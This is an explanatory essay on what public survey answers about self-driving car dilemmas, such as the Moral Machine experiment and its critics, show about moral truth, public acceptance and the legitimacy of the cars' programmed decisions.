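# Public moral judgements about self-driving cars: what they are evidence of, and how they bear on the legitimacy of the cars' decisions

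## What can a judgement about a self-driving car be evidence of?

A self-driving car, or automated vehicle (AV), does all the driving itself, at least on some roads or in some conditions. Robotaxis, which carry paying passengers with no driver inside, already run in some American cities. Their software makes decisions that human drivers used to make, mostly without thinking, such as how fast to pass a school, how much room to leave a cyclist and, very rarely, which way to steer when someone will get hurt whatever happens. For about a decade, psychologists and philosophers have described such situations to members of the public and asked what the car should do. One website, the Moral Machine, collected millions of answers. Engineers and regulators read these answers too, but it is not obvious what they should conclude from them.

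*Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance* (Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues, 2018) describes a car on a street with parked cars on one side and a sidewalk on the other. A child steps out from behind the parked cars, too close for the car to stop. The car could swerve onto the sidewalk, but an adult is walking there. Suppose a survey respondent says the car should spare the child.

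That answer might be evidence about what is right, because if many people think the child has the stronger claim, it probably does. It might be a forecast that people who give this answer will tolerate a car that acts on it and object to one that does not. Or it might be closer to a vote, a citizen's say in a rule that will bind everyone on the road. The same answer needs different support in each case, so it can be worthless as moral evidence and still be a good forecast.

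The idea that moral convictions are evidence has a respectable history. The philosopher W. D. Ross called the convictions of thoughtful and well-educated people "the data of ethics", comparable to sense-perceptions in natural science, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuitionism in Ethics* (2014) recounts. For this to work, the intuition has to be reliable. Henry Sidgwick, writing in the nineteenth century, proposed four checks on a proposition that seems self-evident: it should be clear, survive careful reflection, fit with other such truths and attract general consensus. A big survey bears on the last check and hardly at all on the others. (Sidgwick's own principles fail the test, the encyclopedia notes, so perhaps it is too strict.)

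Ross thought it self-evident that causing harm counts against an action, but he thought people could have only probable opinions about how heavily one such consideration weighs against another. "Spare the child" is a judgement about weights, since everybody agrees that hitting either person is bad, so on Ross's theory it is only a probable opinion. Critics of intuition add that moral intuitions vary a great deal between people, that emotion can distort them, and that people may hold some of them only because doing so helped their ancestors survive. Even a reliable survey of opinion would not establish a moral conclusion by itself because, as Bergmann and colleagues accept, an "ought" does not follow from an "is". Their data can support a normative argument only with a normative premise, such as that people's considered judgements deserve some weight.

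People's moral judgements about self-driving cars can be very good evidence of how the public will react, even when those judgements are mistaken or prejudiced. Visitors to the Moral Machine website, for example, showed a fairly strong preference for sparing people of higher social status. In Behavioral Scientist's *Your (Future) Car's Moral Compass*, one of the site's creators calls this preference troubling and warns that such preferences may not make wise or just policy, but still expects the answers to help predict where a given rule would lead to protests or low sales.

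A forecast needs a link between answers and behaviour, and researchers mostly have to assume one. They can't observe people buying or riding in a future technology, so they substitute what people say they are willing to do, as Fleischer, Schippl and colleagues point out in *Social Acceptance of Automated Driving*. People also change their minds after a bad experience, or after a neighbour's good one. In the best-known warning, *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015), Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues found that participants thought it most moral to program cars to kill their passenger for the greater good, even when they imagined their own child in the car with them. But *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018), summarising Bonnefon's later results, reports that respondents would prefer not to travel in such a car and that laws requiring self-sacrifice would make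 them less willing to buy one. Both the approval and the reluctance are stated preferences, meaning what people say in a survey rather than what they do when the choice is real. The studies therefore show that moral approval is a poor guide to declared willingness, but not how well declared willingness predicts purchases.

If a judgement about a self-driving car is treated as a citizen's say, it would count like a vote, whether or not it shows moral insight or has predictive power. But the judgements must then come from a fair sample of the people whom the rule will bind, and a procedure must give them a proper role. People who visit a website after reading about it in the news are a self-selected sample, and they were taking part in research, not in lawmaking. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich explains that such a procedure is desirable because hard questions about traffic concern everyone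 in a city, so the city has to agree on answers. Counting answers may still be the wrong way to reach agreement. *What should AI see?* (2022) warns that rules drawn from majority intuitions could systematically discriminate against vulnerable minorities, though it finds a role for surveys within a wider public deliberation.

### Acceptance and acceptability

Philosophers of technology distinguish acceptance from acceptability. Acceptance means that people in fact tolerate, support, buy or use a technology, while acceptability depends on whether the technology, or a rule for it, deserves acceptance on ethical grounds.

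Acceptance and acceptability can each occur without the other. An article in Behavioral Scientist describes a hypothetical case in which data recorders show, after millions of miles, that 80 percent of the people killed in crashes involving car A are cyclists and 20 percent are its own passengers, while for car B the proportions are reversed. Car A would probably sell better. If it protects its passengers by pushing danger onto cyclists, its buyers accept it even though it is not acceptable. The percentages alone cannot establish that, because they leave out how many people each car kills. If car A killed a tenth as many people as car B, it might well be the better car. Conversely, Bonnefon's passenger-sacrificing car would not be accepted, but it is acceptable if the participants were right about what is moral.

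Studies of social acceptance and analyses of ethical acceptability cannot replace each other. Taebi (2016), in *Bridging the Gap between Social Acceptance and Ethical Acceptability*, argues that studies of acceptance miss morally relevant features of a technology, particularly when its risks cross borders or generations. Taebi's test case is a nuclear waste repository shared by several countries, where the people who will live nearby in three centuries cannot be surveyed. Ethical analyses, in turn, usually leave out what the affected people think. Taebi's remedy is reflective equilibrium, a method that adjusts general principles and judgements about cases until they cohere. Surveys about self-driving cars can reach the people affected more easily. Fleischer and colleagues observe that many representative surveys treat citizens only as possible buyers or users, and propose also asking whether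 people would accept others' use of the technology where they live.

Researchers do not agree on what "acceptance" and "acceptability" mean. Moesker, Pesch and Doorn (2024), in *Making sense of acceptance and acceptability*, found that usage in research on energy technology varies so much that the concepts lose much of their value. Some psychologists who study automated vehicles use "acceptability" for people's evaluation of the technology before they have tried it and "acceptance" for their willingness to use it afterwards, a distinction that has nothing to do with ethics. *Humans versus machines* asked respondents separately how fair and how acceptable they found various automated decisions, because someone might think a system unfair but still accept it for its efficiency. A reply of "very acceptable" is evidence of acceptance in the philosophers' sense, but even a large number of such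 replies does not establish acceptability.

Acceptance covers a range of attitudes. *Acceptable risk as a psychological judgment* distinguishes judging a risk justified enough to live with from merely enduring it. A cyclist who keeps riding down a street full of robotaxis because there is no other street may only be enduring the risk.

### Perceived and normative legitimacy

Acceptance usually means acceptance of a car or a service. Scheer and Sonnberger argue that this is too narrow, and that people who accept or reject a technology are really responding to the actors who design and govern it. Legitimacy depends on whether those actors were entitled to make the rule and whether they made it properly.

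Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that whoever made a decision was entitled to make it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), the sociologist Max Weber used roughly this concept, and considered a regime legitimate when those who live under it have a certain faith in it, whether from tradition, from a leader's charisma or from trust in its legality. Normative legitimacy depends on whether the entitlement is justified, whatever people believe. A town might trust a robotaxi company's rules because an advertisement said that the regulator had approved them. If the regulator never saw the rules, they have perceived legitimacy but probably lack normative legitimacy. David Beetham objected to Weber along these lines, writing that power over people is legitimate when "it can be justified in terms of their beliefs", and not simply because they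 believe in it.

Neither kind of legitimacy is the same as acceptance. A commuter might take a robotaxi every morning because it is cheap, yet think the company had no right to decide on its own how closely its cars may pass cyclists. A neighbour might think parliament made the rules properly and still refuse to get in. Weber held that belief in legitimacy produces more stable behaviour than self-interest or habit does. This is conjecture for robotaxis, but people who use them only for convenience might quickly stop after a bad crash.

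Heavy use proves little about entitlement either, partly because people get used to things. *Social and Ethical Implications of Digital Crisis Technologies*, which deals with pandemic simulation models, argues that once the use of algorithms in government has become normal, their acceptance cannot settle whether they are legitimate. Getting the rule right does not settle legitimacy either. On the philosopher Philip Pettit's account, a state can be illegitimate because it imposes a just social order in an inappropriate way. By analogy, an engineer could devise a perfectly fair rule for passing cyclists and still have no right to impose it on a city.

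### Which decisions people judge

The choice between the child and the adult is a dilemma case, in which every available action seriously harms someone and the car's action determines who is harmed. Most of the famous surveys use such cases, which descend from the trolley problem in philosophy, about whether to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one. Dilemma cases isolate a moral conflict but are less realistic as a result. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* points out two assumptions in the Moral Machine, which its creators acknowledged: the car identifies every character with complete certainty, and it can predict with certainty who will die.

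Risk distribution is much more common. A car divides the chance of harm among road users through its ordinary choices of speed, distance and lane position. An article in *Behavioral Scientist* describes a car between a truck on its left and a cyclist on its right. The more room the car gives the truck, the closer it gets to the cyclist. This hardly matters on any one trip, but over millions of trips it could decide which group suffers more deaths. The calculation also depends on whose risk the software counts. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) reports that recent planning methods consider risk only from the car's own perspective. The paper presents a planner that can switch between road users' perspectives, and finds that the risk generally looks different from the others' positions.

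Researchers have least studied judgements of everyday conduct, such as yielding, merging and overtaking, where the stakes may be a few seconds or a bit of courtesy. In *Goodness behind a wheel*, Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026) showed ordinary traffic scenes to 457 professional ethicists, as texts or video clips, and then ran a more immersive version with lay participants. The driver's character affected judgements more consistently than whether the driver obeyed the rules or had a collision. But the bad drivers included an abusive parent and a violent hater of animals, and Cecchini and colleagues concede that such strong cues may have inflated the effect. The drivers were also human. People may well see aggression in the way a self-driving car brakes or accelerates, but these studies did not test that.

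### How a car chooses

The planners that engineers describe choose among possible paths for the car, called trajectories, rather than among the people ahead. Detection software, which relies on machine learning, first turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (laser ranging) into a picture of the objects around the car. A second model predicts where each object is likely to go. The planner then generates many trajectories, gives each a penalty score, carries out the one with the lowest score, and starts again a moment later.

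Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, published a version in which the ethics is explicit. It is a research design, and commercial systems may work quite differently. For each trajectory and each road user it computes a risk, the probability of a collision multiplied by the estimated harm on a scale from 0 to 1. The harm estimate depends on things like mass, speed and angle of impact, and on whether the person is inside a vehicle. It ignores age and gender. A trajectory whose risk exceeds a fixed maximum is off limits unless nothing better exists, so a car that cannot overtake a group of cyclists safely stays behind them. Among the permitted trajectories, the cost combines risk, comfort and progress towards the destination. If no permitted trajectory remains, only risk counts. The risk part is

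$$J_{\text{risk}} = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M - w_B J_R$$

where $J_B$ is the average risk across road users, $J_E$ measures how unequal their risks are, $J_M$ reflects the worst harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely, and $J_R$ discounts the risk of people who are themselves responsible for the danger. The $w$'s are weights that the designers choose.

An example with invented numbers shows what the weights do. Suppose that only a cyclist and a passenger are at risk. One trajectory gives the cyclist a risk of 0.0040 and the passenger none, and another gives each of them 0.0022. The first has the lower average risk, 0.0020, so a planner that counted only the average would choose it. But the difference between the two people's risks is 0.0040 on the first trajectory and zero on the second. Leaving the other terms aside, the planner switches to the second when $w_E$ exceeds a twentieth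 of $w_B$. The choice of weights has then moved some of the risk from the cyclist to the passenger, even though nobody wrote a rule about whom to hit.

Designers can also influence crashes without programming a penalty for them. In *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, Basl and Behrends imagine two programmers who disagree about how much of a car's training data should show unavoidable crashes. One argues that training on crashes would make the car worse at ordinary driving and so cause more crashes. If so, the design that saves the most lives overall might, in some rare case, veer into five people to miss one. Leaving crashes out of the training data is still an ethical choice. Bergmann and colleagues point out that having a car just brake and stay in its lane, a popular suggestion, is also an ethical choice.

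The respondent wanted to spare the child, but Geisslinger's planner has no variable for age. If the child had broken a traffic rule by stepping into the road, the planner's responsibility term could give the child's risk somewhat less weight than that of the adult on the sidewalk. To follow the respondent's judgement, engineers would have to make the car estimate ages and then decide how much weight to give each year of age.

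## What do people say a self-driving car should do, and do their answers hold up?

The best-known answers come from the Moral Machine, a website launched in June 2016 as a cross between a survey and a computer game. By the time *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported the global results, about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories had made 39.61 million decisions on the site.

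A visitor to the site sees two pictures of the same accident, typically involving a car whose brakes have just failed. In one, the car stays on course and kills one group, and in the other it swerves and kills a different group. Each group has one to five characters, drawn from a set of 20 that includes a baby, a pregnant woman, executives, homeless people and pets. The visitor answers the question "What should the self-driving car do?" by clicking on one of the two pictures, which are the only options.

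A session consists of 13 dilemmas. One is entirely random, and the other twelve test six attributes twice each: the characters' species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status. An age dilemma, for example, has young characters on one side and old ones on the other. The software randomly sets three more attributes: which group survives if the car does nothing, whether one of the groups is riding in the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. In total there are nine attributes and roughly 26 million possible dilemmas, so hardly anyone sees the same one twice.

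Because the scenarios are generated at random, old characters jaywalk and sit in the car about as often as young ones do. If people still choose to save the young more often, age has to be the reason.

### From clicks to numbers

Awad and colleagues summarise the clicks with the average marginal component effect (AMCE). This is the change in a character's probability of surviving when one attribute flips to its opposite, averaged over all the other attributes. For age the AMCE is 0.49, which doesn't mean that 49 percent of people would save the young. When young and old characters face each other, exactly one side survives, so the two probabilities add up to one:

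$$p_{\text{young}} - p_{\text{old}} = 0.49, \qquad p_{\text{young}} + p_{\text{old}} = 1$$

$$p_{\text{young}} = \frac{1 + 0.49}{2} = 0.745$$

Visitors therefore spared the young in about 74.5 percent of these choices and the old in about 25.5 percent. An AMCE of zero would mean an even split.

Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair list all nine effects in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (2024). The last column of the table shows the result of the same arithmetic for each effect, assuming that one side has the attribute and the other has its opposite.

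| Visitors tended to spare | AMCE | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.58 | 79% |
| More lives over fewer | 0.51 | 75.5% |
| The young over the old | 0.49 | 74.5% |
| Lawful pedestrians over jaywalkers | 0.35 | 67.5% |
| Higher over lower social status | 0.35 | 67.5% |
| The fit over the unfit | 0.16 | 58% |
| Women over men | 0.12 | 56% |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 | 55% |
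| Whoever survives if the car stays on course | 0.06 | 53% |

Awad and colleagues call the top three preferences possible building blocks for machine ethics and consider the bottom two too weak to matter much for policy. Most of these preferences vary in strength between countries.

An average like the AMCE does not show how opinions are distributed. Suppose that 49 percent of visitors always saved the young, and that the other 51 percent ignored age and decided by the traffic light or the number of victims. The second group would still spare the young half the time by chance, which would bring the total to 74.5 percent (49 plus 25.5). So the Moral Machine's result for age is compatible with a majority who think that age should not count at all. It is equally compatible with everybody leaning mildly towards the young.

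The 0.49 figure compares the young with the elderly, so it also doesn't apply when a car could avoid a child who steps out in front of it by swerving into an adult. A lone girl's probability of surviving was only 0.15 higher than a lone adult's.

Awad and colleagues concede that their self-selected visitors may not match any country's population, but suspect that they resemble the internet-connected, technically minded people who will use self-driving cars first. The makeup of the sample has turned out to matter less than the format of the question.

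### Adding a third answer

Someone who thinks a car should ignore gender cannot say so if the only options are killing the man and killing the woman. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, suspected that this forced choice produced some of the inequalities in the Moral Machine's results. In their example, a website that forced people to choose between black and white pedestrians might well reveal a racial bias, but it would not follow that people want the cars on their roads to discriminate by race.

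Bigman and Gray's first study had 2,352 participants from the United States and Britain, in samples that roughly matched the two populations. Instead of the Moral Machine's pictures, participants got questions about how to program cars, each about a single attribute. About half the participants, chosen at random, had two options, such as killing elderly people to save children or the reverse. Their answers closely matched the Moral Machine's pattern, which suggests that self-selection did not produce that pattern, at least in these two countries. The other half could also choose to treat the lives of children and elderly people equally.

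Paulo and colleagues report from the study's supplementary tables that 96.1 percent saved the children when they had to choose. When equal treatment was available, 22.2 percent saved the children and 77.3 percent chose equal treatment. For gender, 87.7 percent saved women when they had to choose, but 97.9 percent chose equal treatment when they could. Even the share who chose to save more lives fell, from 99.6 to 60.0 percent.

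The forced choice does not seem to have created the preference for children. If the 77.3 percent who wanted equal treatment had been indifferent, a forced choice would have split them evenly, and the children would have ended up with about 61 percent instead of the 96.1 percent they got. Different people answered the two versions, but they were assigned at random, so the comparison is fair. Most people who would rather have the car ignore age apparently still favour the child when they have to choose. The version with three options comes closer to measuring the policy people want, because the forced choice measures how they would break a tie.

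The third option was flawed because, unlike the first two, it didn't mention killing, so some participants may have thought equal treatment meant nobody would die. In a second study, with 843 Americans, Bigman and Gray reworded it so that the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for saving the young rose to 38.8 percent, against 61.1 percent for equal treatment, and support for saving more lives rose to 81.6 percent. Most participants still wanted the car to ignore gender (92.6 percent), fitness (88.8 percent) and social status (84.7 percent), but 53.1 percent preferred to spare people who obey the law.

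In a third study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One would decide only by features of the situation, such as the number of people and whether it had to swerve. The other would also consider features like age, gender and status. The first car won 89.9 percent of the votes. This result is not decisive, because participants had to accept or reject the additional features together. Someone who wanted to protect children but had no wish to protect the rich could not vote for that.

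### The reply

In their *Reply to* Bigman and Gray, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues argued that wording can shift answers in either direction. The third option could equally have said that the car "should indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", which is accurate but much less appealing. They calculated that the milder rewording in the second study had already cut "equality" answers by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

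They also argued that Moral Machine visitors who wanted age-blind cars could have ignored age when choosing, and that the age effect would have vanished if millions had done so. But it would have vanished only if nearly all visitors had ignored age. If just over half had ignored it and the rest had always saved the young, the effect would still have been 0.49.

Their better evidence came from an unpublished part of the website. After the 13 dilemmas, visitors could open a page with a slider for each attribute. The age slider, for example, had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and the midpoint meant that age should make no difference. More than 99 percent of the visitors who saw the page moved at least one slider, which gave Awad and colleagues 585,531 sets of answers. The midpoint was the most common position for gender, fitness, pedestrians against passengers, and swerving,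 the four attributes with the weakest effects, but not for species, number, age or lawfulness. The only clear conflict was over social status, where visitors had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas but asked for equal treatment with the slider. Awad and colleagues suspect an implicit bias that the visitors themselves would not want a car to act on.

The sliders do not quite repeat Bigman and Gray's question, because each one started at a position that the software had estimated from the visitor's own clicks. Paulo and colleagues point out that people may not like to contradict what they have just done. Awad and colleagues partly guarded against this by separately analysing the visitors who had moved a given slider, and they found the same pattern. But a small nudge also counts as a move, and someone who starts near the baby's end of the slider may well stop before the middle.

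### What would "equally" mean in a car?

Neither side had told participants what a car that treats people equally would do. Paulo and colleagues see two natural readings. The car might disregard personal characteristics and follow some other rule, such as staying in its lane, or it might choose at random. The difference matters when one group is larger than the other, because a car that chose at random would kill the larger group about half the time. Almost nobody wants a car that does this. Only 0.3 percent of participants in Bigman and Gray's first study asked for a car that saves fewer people. A third possibility is that some participants did not want to make the decision and would have left it to experts.

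*Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman, 2025), which Bigman later wrote with two of his commentators, replaces "equality" with impartiality, in a sense taken from the philosopher Bernard Gert. A choice is impartial with respect to age if age has no influence on it. Impartiality excludes some grounds for a choice without settling it, so the car still needs a decision rule, and who dies depends on the rule. Suppose a car is heading for a mother and her child, and can either stay on course and kill both or swerve and save one of them. An impartial car could never swerve, and so always kill both. It could pick at random among the three options, and kill both a third of the time. Or it could first save as many lives as possible and only then pick at random, in which case it would always save one of the two.

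The experiment gave 102 participants three dilemmas: a child or an elderly person, a doctor or a homeless person, and a man or a woman. Each had three versions, in which the impartial option was to stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between the two kinds of victim from one accident to the next. Overall, participants chose the impartial option 68.1 percent of the time. They chose it most often when it meant staying on course (76.1 percent), less often when it meant choosing at random (67.0 percent), and least often when it meant alternating (61.1 percent).

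The new figures suggest that people prefer that nobody single out the victim. Earlier experimenters had found that people are less outraged by a car that kills at random than by one that deliberately kills members of a particular group, and had concluded that people like randomness. But a lottery is only one way to avoid singling anyone out, and not the most popular one. Staying on course had almost no weight in the Moral Machine, where people also considered the number of victims and other factors, but it seems much more attractive as a rule for cases in which the alternative is to rank people.

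The answers also depended heavily on the dilemma. People chose the impartial option in 89.5 percent of the choices about gender and 73.5 percent of those about status, fairly close to the results of Bigman and Gray's second study. For age, they chose it only 41.2 percent of the time, and the other 58.8 percent of choices saved the young. Across the two earlier studies and this one, support for saving the young rose from 22.2 to 38.8 to 58.8 percent as the alternative became more concrete. The exact figures should be read with caution, since the samples differ and 102 people is not many. Still, some people seem to endorse "equality" between children and the elderly until they see what the car would do to the child.

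### Are the scenarios too strange?

Another objection is that these are the wrong situations to ask about, however many options they include. *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reviews the usual objections to trolley-style scenarios. For such a scenario to happen, a car must be driving too fast towards a crossing, its brakes must fail, it must have no other way to stop, and the pedestrians must stay where they are. In a real crash, more than two actions are possible, and nobody knows in advance how each would end. People may also act differently at the wheel than when they click on pictures at home.

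The last objection is the easiest to answer, because a company that programs a car isn't trying to copy the reflexes of a frightened driver. Surveys should arguably ask what people think best when they have time to think. Awad and colleagues defend the scenarios' simplicity as most experimenters would, by arguing that if a scenario included every detail of a real crash, the answers would apply only to that crash. The 2024 chapter by Paulo and colleagues adds that a strange scenario can still be informative when compared with an equally strange one that differs in one respect. The Moral Machine is built from such comparisons. The philosopher John Harris separately rejects the whole exercise on moral grounds.

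This defence supports the finding that age makes a difference in the scenarios, but it doesn't show that age would make the same difference when the car is unsure who is a child, or when nobody is certain to die. Awad and colleagues left out both kinds of uncertainty to keep the project manageable. They also warned in 2018 that preferences might change once self-driving cars had killed real, named people.

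Awad and colleagues reply to the objection that such dilemmas are improbable by arguing that a single notorious crash could greatly damage public trust, and that the rare dilemma resembles a common one about how to distribute risk. Suppose that conventional cars kill 80 passengers and 20 cyclists. One program for self-driving cars would cut this to 15 passengers and 5 cyclists, and another to 1 passenger and 19 cyclists. Both save 80 lives, but they distribute the risk differently. Awad and colleagues accept that people's answers about cases where death is certain are only a starting point for choosing between such programs.

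### Chances instead of certain deaths

Researchers in Germany asked 1,807 people about risk directly in a representative survey. Each person saw a drawing of a self-driving car between two other road users and could drag the car left or right in 99 small steps. They learned that a collision was very unlikely but would kill everyone involved, and that it became more likely as the gap narrowed. The total probability of a collision was lowest when the car was exactly in the middle.

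Someone who only wants to avoid crashes should therefore leave the car in the middle, but someone who wants to avoid deaths might move it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the car is empty, the vehicle on the left has five people in it, and the vehicle on the right has one. In the middle, the car has a 1 in 100,000 chance of hitting each vehicle. Moving right halves the chance of hitting the left vehicle and doubles the chance of hitting the right one. The total chance of a crash rises from 2 to 2.5 in 100,000, but the expected number of deaths falls from 6 to 4.5 per 100,000 trips, because the more likely crash is the one with fewer victims.

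On average, respondents put the car closer to the vehicle with fewer people in it, and moved it further when the numbers were more lopsided. They did the same when they imagined themselves inside the self-driving car, although this raised their own risk. In a follow-up with about a hundred of the respondents, 92 percent correctly said that the middle was safest for them, so confusion is unlikely to explain their choice. By contrast, participants in studies by Bonnefon and colleagues approved of cars that sacrifice their passengers but did not want to ride in one. People may find it easier to accept a slightly higher chance of dying than certain death. Respondents also faced no real risk, which makes it easy to be generous.

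Survey respondents gave cyclists a little more room than a car with one person in it, but the difference was too small to be sure of. This doesn't show that people care little about cyclists, because every collision in the survey was fatal for everybody. The best reason to give cyclists more room is that they are much more easily killed, and that reason did not apply here.

Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, surveyed almost 11,000 people in eight countries about how self-driving cars should handle risk. The vast majority in every country did not want the car simply to minimise the probability of an accident, and preferences were strikingly similar across cultural zones. An engineer who aims only to avoid collisions is therefore not doing what most respondents wanted, even though that aim sounds neutral.

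Björn Meder and colleagues found that people also preferred staying on course when outcomes were uncertain. In their experiment, described in Lab Manager's *To Crash or Swerve?*, people chose between a car that brakes in its lane and one that swerves. The title of their paper refers to "a preference for defaults". The scenes used by Cecchini and colleagues suggest that in everyday traffic people also judge the driver's character, which none of the Moral Machine's attributes captures.

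### Not knowing which person you are

People's answers may also depend on where they imagine themselves. *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* compared people taking the perspective of a passenger, a pedestrian or an uninvolved observer, and found that the perspective strongly determined which action they preferred. This makes the answers harder to use as a guide to policy, since everybody is a pedestrian on some days and a passenger on others.

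One remedy is the veil of ignorance, an idea of the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that a just social order is one that selfish people would choose if they did not know what place they would have in it. Suppose a car must kill either its one passenger or five pedestrians, and you have an equal chance of being any of the six. Your chance of surviving is one in six if the car protects its passenger and five in six if it sacrifices the passenger. Even a completely selfish person should therefore prefer a car that sacrifices its passenger.

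Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, asked participants to imagine not knowing which of the affected people they would be, and then to judge the real case. These participants made more utilitarian choices than others did about a policy for self-driving cars, meaning choices that produce more good overall. The same happened with a classic philosophical dilemma, a medical dilemma, and a choice between giving real money to a more or less effective charity. Huang and colleagues could rule out some other explanations, such as that the exercise had only made people think of a particular number, or that taking any other person's perspective would have worked as well. So the preference for saving more lives gets stronger when people try to be impartial.

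The veil also affects views about age, which is less expected. In a later project, reported in *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias*, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues asked people to choose a policy on ventilators for COVID-19 patients as though they didn't know their own age. In two studies, with 414 and 1,276 participants, this moved opinion towards saving younger patients. It reversed the view of older participants, who had opposed favouring the young.

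A hospital usually knows how old its patients are, so the ventilator result may not carry over to cars. If it did, it would be hard to dismiss the preference for the young as a thoughtless answer that disappears on reflection. But the veil isn't a neutral test of this preference. It directs people to their own prospects, and a person who might turn out to be young has more years to lose. It also gives people no way to express the objection that a machine shouldn't rank people by age at all.

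### Talking instead of clicking

People raise objections like that more easily in conversation. For *Ethical autonomous vehicles*, a master's thesis at the University of Turku in Finland, Saarinen (2024) interviewed five people about five crash scenarios and had them defend their choices. A few weeks later the five met online for a little over an hour to look for a common answer to each scenario. They followed the rules of discourse ethics, a method associated with the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, in which participants must give reasons sincerely and stay open to those of others. If they could not all agree, a majority was enough.

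In one scenario, the car could save either a child or an elderly person. In the interviews, three of the five interviewees chose the child, mostly because a child has more years left to live. All five already thought it deeply problematic to give a car the ability to rank people, but this did not lead the three to change their answers. In the group, the majority then decided that the car must not consider personal characteristics at all.

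The group also put another aim, confining harm, ahead of minimising it. The group thought the risk should by default stay with the car's user, who chose to get in, and pass to other people only if they caused the danger, for example by crossing on red. Three of the five would have let the car hit three pedestrians rather than steer into one uninvolved bystander, and the discussion changed nobody's mind about this. The group also wanted the car to behave predictably. One participant said that traffic would become "a total wild west" if obeying the rules did not make people safer.

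Saarinen infers that ranking people by age may be popular only in studies where nobody has to defend it. That might be true, but one participant suggested another explanation, saying that most people would hit the elderly person if they had to hit somebody, "But saying it out loud is quite difficult." Group discussion can improve people's judgements or make them keep quiet. The study cannot show which happened, since it had five participants, most of them presumably university graduates because Saarinen had looked for people who could argue well. It is best treated as a hint that answers can change when people must give reasons, and as a source of considerations that the Moral Machine gave respondents no way to express.

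### Which findings survive

The preference for saving more lives holds up best. It shrinks when people can choose equal treatment, but a majority keeps it in both of Bigman and Gray's versions. It also appears when people use the sliders or place cars between other vehicles, and the veil of ignorance strengthens it. The exception is the Turku group, where the objection was to a car that steers into a bystander to save more lives overall. No large survey has tested this objection properly. It seems safer to conclude that people treat saving more lives as a strong reason than as a rule that overrides all others.

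The preference for sparing people who obey the law also holds up, though more narrowly. A bare majority chose it over equal treatment, it was clear when people answered with sliders, and the Turku participants said more in its favour than in favour of almost any other preference. The preference for sparing humans over pets is the strongest, but Bigman and Gray left it out of their studies, so it has been tested only with sliders.

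When given the option, large majorities reject the preferences for women, fit people and people of high social status as a basis for programming cars. They reject the preference for high status even though it was as strong in the Moral Machine as the one for lawful pedestrians.

Age is the hard case because people's answers depend on how the question is put. Almost everyone favours the young when age is only a tie-breaker, but support for favouring them as a policy has ranged from 22 to 59 percent, depending on the alternative offered. The veil of ignorance and the group discussion move that support in opposite directions. A regulator could cite the same study to justify protecting children, since 96.1 percent favoured the young, or to justify forbidding any ranking by age, since 77.3 percent chose equal treatment.

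## Why do different groups expect different things?

The Moral Machine's global averages don't show how answers differed between countries. Awad and colleagues calculated the site's nine effects separately for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents. An algorithm then merged the countries with the most similar scores into small groups, and the most similar groups into larger ones, producing a tree with three large clusters near the top.

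The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin American countries, France, and some current and former French territories.

Southern visitors favoured the young and people of high status more strongly than visitors elsewhere, and Eastern visitors favoured both less strongly. Southern visitors also had an unusually strong preference for women and for fit people, and a weaker preference for humans over pets. The clusters hardly differed in how they weighed jaywalkers against people crossing legally, or pedestrians against passengers.

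These comparisons are relative because Awad and colleagues, before sorting the countries, put all nine effects on a common scale that shows how far each country lies above or below the average country. A low Eastern score for age therefore means a weaker preference for the young, not a preference for the old. The common scale also gives the weak preference for staying on course as much influence on the sorting as the strong preference for saving more lives.

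Clustering algorithms find clusters in almost any data, and the analyst decides how many to report. But these three clusters roughly match an independent map of the world's cultures, and they reappeared when Awad and colleagues included only visitors who had looked at the pictures without opening the written descriptions. Language is probably not the explanation, because Spain is next to Portugal in the Western cluster rather than with Spanish-speaking Latin America.

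### What the correlations leave open

Awad and colleagues also found that the preferences correlated with other features of a country. Visitors from individualistic countries had a stronger preference for saving the larger group. Visitors from collectivist countries, where respect for elders tends to matter more, had a weaker preference for saving the young. Visitors from countries with more unequal incomes favoured high-status characters more, and those from poorer countries with weaker rule of law were more lenient towards jaywalkers. The preference for women was stronger in countries where women have better prospects of health and survival.

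Awad and colleagues suggest two possible explanations for the link between a country's inequality and its people's answers. Living with inequality may teach people to value the rich more, or egalitarian norms may shape both the economy and the answers, in which case inequality would not be a cause. They say they are not trying to establish the cause.

Another problem is that a correlation between countries is not direct evidence about individuals. Suppose that in one country a fifth of the people feel that the old deserve special respect, and the age effect is 0.6. In another, four fifths feel that way, and the effect is 0.4. Both averages could arise if the effect were 0.33 among people who feel that way and 0.67 among everyone else. They could also arise if everyone in the first country had an effect of 0.6 and everyone in the second had 0.4, whatever they thought of the old, perhaps because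 the two countries teach road safety differently. Only a comparison of people within one country could distinguish these explanations.

The Moral Machine allows a limited comparison between groups, since 492,921 visitors also answered questions about their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion. None of these six traits changed any of the nine preferences by as much as 0.1, and none reversed a preference. Older visitors also spared the young on average. In the ventilator study, older participants were at first less generous to the young, perhaps because their own lives could have depended on the policy.

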